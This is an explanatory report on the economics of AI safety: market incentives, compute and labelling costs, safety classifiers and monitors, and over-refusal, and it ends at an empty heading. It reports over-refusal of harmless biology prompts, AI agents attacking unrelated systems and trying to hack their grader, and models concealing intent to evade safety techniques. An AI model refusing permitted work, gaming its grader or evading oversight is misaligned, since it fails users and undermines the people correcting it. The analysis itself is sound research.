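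Purchases give little sign that a reputation for safety decides which AI platform a business buys. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. A third chose OpenAI, 24 percent chose Google and 11 percent chose Anthropic. A business might pick a platform because its programmers already know it, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

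Price matters increasingly to businesses that use AI. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 23 percent of businesses named the cost of processing text as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11 percent a month earlier. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

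Customers react quickly to faults they can see. When heavy users thought Claude had got worse in the spring of 2026, they complained loudly, and *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company as scrambling to respond. In City AM's *Claude was the nice guy of AI*, one business says it now designs its systems so that it can change AI providers at any moment. An AI company whose model becomes unreliable can therefore lose sales within weeks. The developers interviewed in that article also complained about Anthropic's restrictions on its platform, so customers who can switch this easily may leave over some precautions too.

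Customers may react less to an incident that doesn't affect them. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that, while being graded on a task, attacked unrelated computer systems and tried to hack the grader. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the incident in late August 2026. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, partly because OpenAI's new model was impressive. A single quarter can't show that customers ignored the incident, since some may have left OpenAI and been replaced by others who wanted the new model.

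None of these surveys or sales figures isolates how much buyers will pay for safety. To measure that, someone would have to compare models with similar prices and abilities but different safety test results, and see which ones customers chose.

### Whether RLHF made chatbots sell

RLHF is the best-known case of safety research with commercial value, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether this has been good. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has defended the work against critics who think it sped up the AI race. The argument became heated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

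Critics argue that RLHF removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots. Earlier chatbots tended to say offensive things, and writing enough good example conversations to train this out would have been laborious and imprecise. One critic said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for well over a year with far less success. The same critic argued that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

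Christiano thought this greatly overstated RLHF's contribution. The underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3. OpenAI had also released two similar models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, and the RLHF model was only modestly better. He expected that training on good conversations would have produced almost the same product. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because the public hadn't realised what language models could already do, and people would soon have found out anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He also believed that other researchers at OpenAI would have adopted RLHF without encouragement from people worried about safety.

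A few months later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The critic took this as a test of Christiano's claim, because Microsoft seemed to have trained Sydney on examples instead of using RLHF, and the result looked commercially unusable. That account of its training was an outsider's guess. Another participant argued that, however Sydney was trained, two models can get similar average scores on standard tests and still behave very differently when thousands of users try to provoke them, and that this difference may decide whether a company can sell the product.

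Christiano and the critic ended up agreeing more about how much ChatGPT had increased investment than about the consequences. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2 to 5 percent to a total defined that broadly. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn additional large companies into the race.

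Christiano conceded that researchers would have lost less than he once believed by waiting for others to develop RLHF. He had expected RLHF to lead quickly to more ambitious safety methods, such as having models debate each other so that a person can judge the result, but these methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had thought.

If the critics are right about ChatGPT, RLHF paid for itself many times over, and that profit is what worries them. If Christiano is right, RLHF did little harm but also had little commercial advantage over simpler training. We can't infer much about the market for safety testing from either view, because RLHF made chatbots more helpful as well as less offensive, and customers could notice both within minutes.

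### Faults that customers cannot see

The main objection to relying on customers is that they can judge only what they experience. Suppose the bank's model handles 100,000 conversations a month. If one developer's model is abusive once in 10,000 conversations and another's once in 100,000, the bank will see about ten abusive replies a month from the first and one from the second, so it can tell almost immediately which is better.

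Now suppose that the first model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a catastrophe somewhere in the world, and the second a 1 in 10,000 chance. The second is again ten times safer. But over ten years there is a 99 percent chance that nothing happens with the first model and a 99.9 percent chance with the second, so the bank will almost certainly notice no difference. Even if it knew the figures, it would have less reason to pay for the safer model, because most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer that follows the market would spend heavily on reducing abusive replies, needless refusals and wrong answers, and much less on testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

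Buyers can easily set aside such risks while they remain hypothetical. When Anthropic withdrew one of its safety promises in 2026, an expert named Sundararajan told CNN (2026) that AI's existential risks were still largely "conceptual" and that the decision mattered more for Anthropic than for the future of AI.

People who think safety pays can reply that the two kinds of work overlap. A developer that has hired testers and built tools to stop abusive replies can use many of them against dangerous instructions. Outside experts can also look for problems that customers miss, as supervisors inspect a bank's books for its depositors. Amodei cites banking supervision as a precedent for his embedded evaluators. If the experts publish their findings, a careful developer can point to them, and a large customer can insist on them before signing a contract.

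The overlap helps only if good behaviour in everyday use is a sign of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has given investors a reason to doubt that it is. The company says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are trying to do, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. The bank could then infer less about rare cases from a model's pleasant, reliable everyday behaviour, and evaluators would also find those cases harder to assess.

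Evaluators also can't make a customer care about harm to strangers. Insurance could partly make up for this, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careful developers less. But in the passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole industry. An insurer that caps its payouts has no reason to offer a discount for preventing losses above the cap.

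## What safety training and testing cost in computing

In 2022 OpenAI published how much computing it took to train GPT-3 and then to turn it into InstructGPT. The models are old by 2026 standards, but the comparison is unusually specific.

OpenAI started from GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters. It hired about 40 contractors, screening them partly on how well they spotted harmful output. The first stage of training used example replies to about 13,000 prompts. For another data set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies each. Ranking used their time efficiently, because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. OpenAI kept the reward model small, at 6 billion parameters, to save computing.

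The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. The safety results were much weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful reply, but did no better without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, since it had learned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI put helpfulness first during training, even for potentially harmful requests.

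Computing on this scale is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a full day. Fine-tuning the largest model on example replies took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, while GPT-3's original training took 3,640. Together, the two stages used 1.8 percent as much computing as the original training.

The 1.8 percent figure is too low an estimate of what safety cost in that it leaves out wages, testing and experimental runs. OpenAI says the experimental runs were also cheap, but gives no number. Leike's guess of 5 to 20 percent for the whole project suggests that the final runs were a small part of the total. In another respect the figure is too high, because most of the training went towards making the model useful.

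Other fine-tuning from that period also took little computing. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use a calculator or a web browser, and found that the fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. They put InstructGPT at about 0.31 percent, which doesn't match OpenAI's own figures, though both are small. They also estimated that GPT-3 would have needed more than 3,900 times as much training to follow instructions as well as InstructGPT did.

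Testing adds little computing if each test is a short question. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. Putting 100,000 questions to a model of GPT-3's size, with 1,000 tokens per exchange, would take 0.4 petaflop/s-days, about 0.01 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Testing agents takes more computing because a single attempt can go on for hours. Ten thousand attempts of a million tokens each would take about 40 petaflop/s-days, a little over 1 percent of the training total.

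### Lost capability

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores below GPT-3's on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. OpenAI worried that losses like these would encourage people to use less aligned models.

OpenAI's remedy was to mix some of the original pretraining into RLHF. At each step, the training algorithm pushed the model both towards replies that the reward model scored highly and towards predicting ordinary text from the pretraining collection. The model could then no longer raise its score by forgetting what it had learned. This reduced the performance losses on every test. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. OpenAI also tried a simpler option, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model,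 but this lowered the reward score considerably, and the reading comprehension results never fully recovered.

*Safety Tax* (2025) gave a further round of safety fine-tuning to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models became less harmful, but their accuracy fell significantly on three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two training datasets compared, SafeChain and DirectRefusal, DirectRefusal improved safety more but also reduced accuracy more. The paper also found that training a model to reason had weakened its existing safety training, so a developer may have to repeat some safety work whenever it improves a model's reasoning.

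Researchers have since tried many ways of reducing this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the others. *SAVeR²* (2026) picks training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls some loss of general performance inevitable and reports that a slight loss remained in earlier studies even after mitigation. "Inevitable" seems too strong given the HellaSwag result, but a small average loss is plausible.

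It is unclear how much of this applies to the leading developers. *Safety Tax* added safety training as a separate stage after reasoning training, and its conclusion is explicitly about that order. A developer that mixes safety examples into the rest of post-training may lose less.

### Wrongly refused requests

Customers are more likely to notice a refusal than a lost point on a reasoning test. For ordinary requests, though, excessive refusal has mostly gone away. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran the classic tests for it on six models and found scores close to the maximum, so the tests barely distinguish one model from another.

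In biology, however, some models refuse many harmless prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 such prompts to two of Anthropic's models, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 percent. Mistral Large 3, from a French developer, refused only 0.6 percent of the full set of prompts, which included more sensitive ones, so its low rate may reflect a lack of caution as much as good judgement. The framing of the prompts also mattered a great deal, and one alternative framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6 percent to 86.7 percent. With only 12 harmless prompts, the exact percentages are imprecise, but Opus 4.7 clearly refused often enough to hinder a biologist using it.

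*BioFirewall* (2026) tested newer models on biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 wrongly refused requests less than a fifth as often as Sonnet 5, yet the two differed so little in caution about toxins that the gap could be chance. So a developer can remove many wrong refusals without giving up much safety, though it has to work on distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

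Excessive caution can make a model useless for some jobs, such as filtering abusive posts, which the model has to read. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, found that GPT-oss 20B, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download, failed to respond to more than 90 percent of items. *GMP* counted empty replies as refusals, though some could have been technical faults.

### Why the 2022 ratio is out of date

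InstructGPT's post-training used 1.8 percent as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, which sets a rough ceiling on what its safety fine-tuning used. The ceiling is higher for current models because post-training now also includes reinforcement learning that teaches them to program, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks. Outsiders can't calculate the current ratio because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish how they divide a model's training between the stages, and the ratio would mostly measure capability training anyway.

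Counting operations also understates the price of reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating responses, which uses the chips inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that reinforcement learning gets less than half as much useful work out of a chip as pretraining does. If the figure were exactly half, InstructGPT's RLHF would have cost 3.3 percent as much money as GPT-3's training, although it took only 1.6 percent as many operations.

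A bigger problem is that the ratio covers only final training runs, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that the share was also small at two Chinese developers, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on a single video model, and without that model's family it would be about 12 percent. The size of a safety budget therefore depends mainly on how much of the remaining money goes to safety experiments, and we can infer almost nothing about that from the cost of one model's safety fine-tuning.

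### Safeguards that run on every query

InstructGPT's safety training was a one-time expense, but the bill for misuse classifiers grows with every query.

Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which block help with weapons such as pathogens and nerve agents, increased computing by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads the question and answer together, which worked better but increased computing by 50 percent. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the version Anthropic settled on increases computing by about 1 percent and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

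The saving comes from screening conversations in two stages. As a model writes, it produces internal numbers that partly indicate whether the conversation is harmful. A probe, a very simple calculation on those numbers, checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while the 27-billion-parameter model it monitors needs around 54 billion, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the larger classifier adds 25 percent to the computation for each conversation it checks, but checks only 4 percent of conversations, it adds 1 percent on average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's model, cites other work in which a two-stage system caught most of what a full language model would, using little more computation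 than the probe alone.

Monitoring AI agents can still take a lot of computing. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Constantin reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that the system covers only the riskiest work and that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. If that work made up a tenth of the company's computing, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total. OpenAI has good reason to look for a design that uses less computing, and Anthropic's experience suggests that one may exist.

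### What firms have said about their safety share

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company disbanded the team less than a year later. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to that amount. Kahn also reports that managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, but Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned online article, says the team actually received 1 to 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. This is consistent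 with Kahn's account but is much weaker evidence.

The promise was also vaguer than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. It also referred only to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at three times a year. If the team had received 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year while the total tripled annually, OpenAI would have kept its promise, but the team's share of the total would have fallen to 1.7 percent in the second year and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

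The episode shows that long-term research is the easiest safety work to cut. Customers won't accept a released model without some safety training, but nobody outside the company notices if a research team waits three months for chips. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI skimped on safety fine-tuning or testing for the models it was selling, since the team's job was long-term research.

Outsiders have tried to estimate the safety share from what companies publish. In January 2026 an independent analyst had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety and other work. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. The count is better evidence about publishing habits than about spending. It left out a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and it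 gave a short post the same weight as a year-long project. Companies also keep secret most of the research that improves their best models, while DeepMind publishes a lot of work in other sciences.

Anthropic released a more direct figure in September 2026, estimating that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). That week could be unrepresentative, and the company decided for itself what counted as safety. Anthropic also said that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so the share of computing doesn't measure the total effort. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*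 that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Outside checks would make the numbers more useful, but they would have to be precise. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of every job their chips run and publish the totals. They think careful auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capability research, but not to reliably check a safety share of only about 6 percent.

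A company that wants to raise the share of computing that goes to safety has to take it from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers worsens their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capability research delays the next model, which gives safety research more time but also makes customers wait for improvements. In the model's main case, moving customers' computing to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Cutting capability research as well lowers it by no more than another percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The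 distinction is still useful for understanding the pressure on firms, because taking chips from customers reduces a company's revenue, while taking them from capability research slows it relative to its rivals.

### Could the cost make a firm skip safety training?

The table applies the rates above to the budgets of a large developer, Anthropic, and a small one, MiniMax. It uses Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 and MiniMax in the first nine months of that year. Percentages in brackets are shares of each firm's total spending. The first row assumes that safety fine-tuning costs 1.8 percent as much as final training runs, and that those runs took a tenth of Anthropic's research computing, as they did at OpenAI.

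| Expense | Anthropic | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at InstructGPT's ratio | $7 million (0.1%) | $0.6 million (0.2%) |
| Safety work at 6% of research computing | $246 million (2.5%) | $9 million (2.7%) |
| Classifiers that add 23.7% to the cost of serving customers | $640 million (6.6%) | $9 million (2.9%) |
| Classifiers that add 1% | $27 million (0.3%) | $0.4 million (0.1%) |

These figures are illustrations, and the first row could easily be several times too low for a current model. Even at ten times the amount, fine-tuning would cost Anthropic less than 1 percent of its budget and MiniMax less than 2 percent. Developers also have little reason to skip it to save money, because much of the same training makes the model worth buying.

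For a leading developer, computing costs are more likely to affect safeguards and safety research. A classifier that adds nearly a quarter to the cost of every query is a serious expense for a company losing billions of dollars, and managers would be tempted to use it on fewer conversations. They would have little reason to do so if it added only 1 percent. Safety research is more vulnerable to cuts because every chip it uses could be used to train the next model instead.

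Safety work that grows with a developer's models or sales takes the same share of computing at a small firm as at a large one, but some costs don't shrink with the firm. If developing a good classifier took $5 million of computing, that would be 0.1 percent of Anthropic's research computing and 3.5 percent of MiniMax's. Small firms can lower the cost by copying published methods, and they can skip original safety research. They may also worry more about lost capability, because a few points on a reasoning benchmark can matter a great deal to a company trying to show that it has caught up. Computing costs alone could lead a small developer to test less and run weaker safeguards, but they give it little reason to leave out basic safety training.

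## What human feedback costs and who does the work

The cost of making a model less toxic includes both computing and examples of what counts as toxic. Developers have traditionally obtained these examples by paying people to read abusive text and judge it. Each judgement is cheap, but the work can harm the people who do it, and developers increasingly use other AI models for it.

### How people make toxicity data

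Some workers read passages of text and label whether each one contains, for example, hate speech or a description of sexual abuse. The developer trains a classifier on these labels and uses it to block toxic replies or to remove toxic text from the next model's training data. Other workers compare pairs of replies for RLHF.

The comparisons have to include prompts that try to draw out harmful replies, because a model's answer to a gardening question reveals little about how it handles a racist question. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 family of models, released that year. Each worker wrote a prompt, read two replies from different versions of the model, picked the better one and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. For safety work, Meta told workers to concentrate on prompts designed to draw out harmful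 replies.

Only 18 percent of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe reply with an unsafe one. Both replies were safe in 47 percent and both were unsafe in 35 percent. The pairs in those two groups are still useful for training, but they don't directly contrast safe and unsafe behaviour.

Developers also pay for checks on the work. They can give the same pair of replies to several people and measure how often they agree, or have researchers inspect a sample. Close calls are the main difficulty. Meta's reward model for safety predicted a worker's choice 94 percent of the time when the worker had found one reply significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time, little better than chance, when the worker had seen almost no difference.

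### Why workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one reply refuses while the other gives a detailed plan. The plan is more helpful in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked, but the refusal is safer. A worker comparing the replies must decide how much helpfulness and safety each count, and another worker may decide differently.

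Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, avoided this by having workers judge harmlessness and helpfulness separately. Workers first marked each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the replies once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Workers agreed with each other 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on harmlessness, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall judgement. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgements but less than 80 percent of the overall ones. The developer pays for more judgements per pair, but each one is more reliable.

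Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness (R) and another to score harm (C), with harmful replies scoring above zero and safe ones below. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries to maximise R − λC. The weight λ rises while average harm is above a chosen limit and falls once it is within the limit, so the model doesn't keep getting more cautious after it is safe enough. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights. Very high or low weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

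After three rounds of training with human feedback, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent, and people also found the model more helpful. Alpaca-7B is a small model that readily gave harmful answers before this training, so a current commercial model would have much less room to improve.

The project used about 95,000 pairs of replies. Both replies were unsafe in 44 percent of pairs in the first round, but in only 6 percent by the third. From the second round on, researchers had to attack the model deliberately to find prompts that still produced harmful replies. The cost of finding each new failure therefore probably rises as a model gets safer, even if wages stay the same.

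### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI in Kenya

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to build a detector for toxic text, which became part of ChatGPT.

Perrigo (2023) investigated the project for Time magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using interviews with four workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. Sama disputed several of the findings.

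| | Time's documents and interviews | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Available at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

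At the pace the workers described, OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents per passage, of which a labeller on the lowest wage received 5 to 8 cents. At the pace Sama gave, 70 passages, OpenAI paid $1.61 per passage. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long.

All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse. They were entitled to see counsellors but said they rarely did because of pressure to work faster. OpenAI told Time that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

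Sama cancelled its labelling work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories for a separate project, and OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication. Workers said their managers instead attributed the cancellation to an article Time had just published about Sama's Facebook moderators. Most of the labellers moved to other work without the $70 monthly bonus for handling explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One told Time that the work had been a way to provide for their families. Ending harmful work can therefore leave workers poorer unless the company offers them other work at the same pay.

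### Data workers in 2025 and 2026

Sama stopped moderating content and labelling text in 2023 and focused on labelling images and video, which could also be distressing. An investigation by two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa found that Sama's workers had to label footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of which showed people in the bathroom, pornography or bank card details (summarised in HapaKenya, 2026).

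Meta ended its contract with Sama in April 2026, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi. *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* (allAfrica) attributes the scale of the cuts to the Kenyan industry's dependence on a few foreign technology companies. *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026) reports that the workers, many of whom trained AI, had six days' notice. In November, Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, citing lawsuits, according to *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

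The best-known lawsuits concern Facebook moderation, which exposes workers to similar material. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, describes three cases against Meta still in progress in March 2026, including one by Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama. Tech-ish reports that 184 former moderators were also waiting for a ruling, which the court had postponed again in February. If such claims succeed, outsourcing firms may charge more for disturbing work or refuse it, and either would give developers another reason to automate.

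Complaints about pay and conditions also come from outside Africa. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks and a lack of mental health protection among the problems of data workers in the United States. This is a union's report, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Companies rarely publish what toxicity labellers earn, and the payslips from 2021 are still unusually detailed evidence.

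### What Llama 2's comparisons would cost

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 but didn't publish what it paid for them. *The Economics of Alignment* (Sarr, 2025) uses a price of 30 to 67 cents per comparison, which would put the total between about $425,000 and $950,000.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) gives the upper price. It applies Google Cloud's charge for labelling text, about 11 cents per 50 words, to a task with 304 words to read. Meta's examples averaged about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, so labelling one would cost about $1.30 at the same rate. For 2026, Lambert gives a range from about $1 for one human judgement to more than $10 per prompt.

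Training all four sizes of Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours on graphics processors. At Sarr's rental price of $2.50 an hour, that comes to $8.3 million.

| Price per comparison | Cost of all comparisons | Relative to $8.3 million of computing |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.43 million | 5% |
| $0.67 | $0.95 million | 11% |
| $1.30 | $1.8 million | 22% |
| $10 | $14.2 million | 171% |

The largest model accounted for $4.3 million of the computing cost. At Sarr's prices, the comparisons would cost 10 to 22 percent as much as training that model alone. Meta probably paid less by using its own chips than it would have by renting them, which would make all these percentages higher. But the comparisons covered helpfulness as well as safety, so toxicity data accounted for only part of their cost.

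Even so, the human data probably cost more than the fine-tuning runs that used it. InstructGPT's fine-tuning took 1.8 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training, well below the lowest share in the table. A developer can therefore save more on safety training through cheaper human judgements than through cheaper computing.

### The claim that human data costs more than computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that AI companies spent 3.1 times as much on human data in 2024 as on computing for final training runs. They added up the estimated revenue of large data suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with the reported cost of training six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

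The two totals differ in scope. Data suppliers have many customers besides the developers of those six models, and they sell data for experiments as well as final runs, while the computing total leaves out experiments. If final runs were a tenth of all research computing across the industry, as they were at OpenAI in 2024, human data would have cost about 31 percent as much as research computing.

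Zhu and Kang also estimate that spending on data grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while the cost of computing rose by a factor of 1.3. They acknowledge that the 88-fold increase is largely due to Mercor's exceptional growth, which they don't expect to continue.

One of Zhu and Kang's examples is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company MiniMax trained with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 problems. The computing cost about $500,000. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to prepare each problem, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the cost of computing. They point out that even at $10 each, the data would cost nearly three times as much as the computing. However, MiniMax didn't say that people had prepared all the problems, so it may have spent far less. At 67 cents each, the price of an ordinary comparison, the data would cost only 19 percent as much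 as the computing.

The price depends mostly on who does the work. Sarr puts a specialist's judgement at $5 to $50 and a rare expert's at more than $100. Developers buy expert data mainly to improve capability. For example, they pay mathematicians to write hard problems whose answers a program can check. The $14 million in the MiniMax example would pay for about 21 million ordinary comparisons, far more than Meta collected for Llama 2. Growth in the data industry is therefore poor evidence that safety data has become expensive or that developers are buying more of it.

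Some safety data needs experts. Most people can recognise a slur, but only someone with training can tell whether an answer about a virus would help an attacker. At $50 each, 10,000 such judgements would cost $500,000. A leading developer could afford that, but a small one might well decide to do without them.

### Replacing people with AI feedback

Anthropic showed in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that a developer could train a model to be less harmful without human labels for harm. The developer writes a short list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, the model produces a reply, criticises it using one of the principles, and rewrites it. If a reply to a user with noisy neighbours contains an ethnic slur, the model should notice the slur and remove it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of replies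 using the principles, and its choices train a reward model. Anthropic still used people to judge which replies were more helpful.

Anthropic's main stated reasons for training models with AI feedback based on written principles were to learn how AI could help supervise AI, to stop models from evading difficult questions, and to save time. A developer that changes its mind about what a model should refuse can edit the principles instead of collecting new labels from people. Saving money was not among the main reasons Anthropic gave.

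AI labels are also much cheaper. Lee and colleagues calculated that an AI label cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 rates, compared with 67 cents for a human one. The 6 cents covers judging each pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, because models tend to favour a reply for its position. It excludes the cost of setting up the system, and the human figure excludes the cost of training workers. The gap has since widened. Lambert puts an AI judgement at less than 1 cent in 2026, so labelling all of Llama 2's comparisons this way would cost under $15,000.

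The cheaper AI labels worked surprisingly well. When Lee and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on AI and human feedback, people rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback model and 64 percent before either kind of training. People liked the two trained models about equally for summaries and helpful conversation. The harmlessness result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that refused every request would score 100 percent, but it gives no sign that AI feedback makes a model more toxic.

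A developer can also combine human and model labels. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a model labels every pair of responses, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then sort the pairs by how well each label matches the reward model's scores. A strong match suggests that the label is right. They reverse the labels that the scores contradict very strongly, and people judge the doubtful cases in between. The researchers then train a new reward model on the corrected data and repeat the process.

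On two public datasets, this approach matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent of the human work. For a project the size of Llama 2, at $1 per human judgement and 1 cent per AI judgement, the cost would fall from $1.4 million to a little over $100,000. Two datasets are a narrow test, so a developer would need to check the saving on its own safety data.

### Errors that come from the judging model

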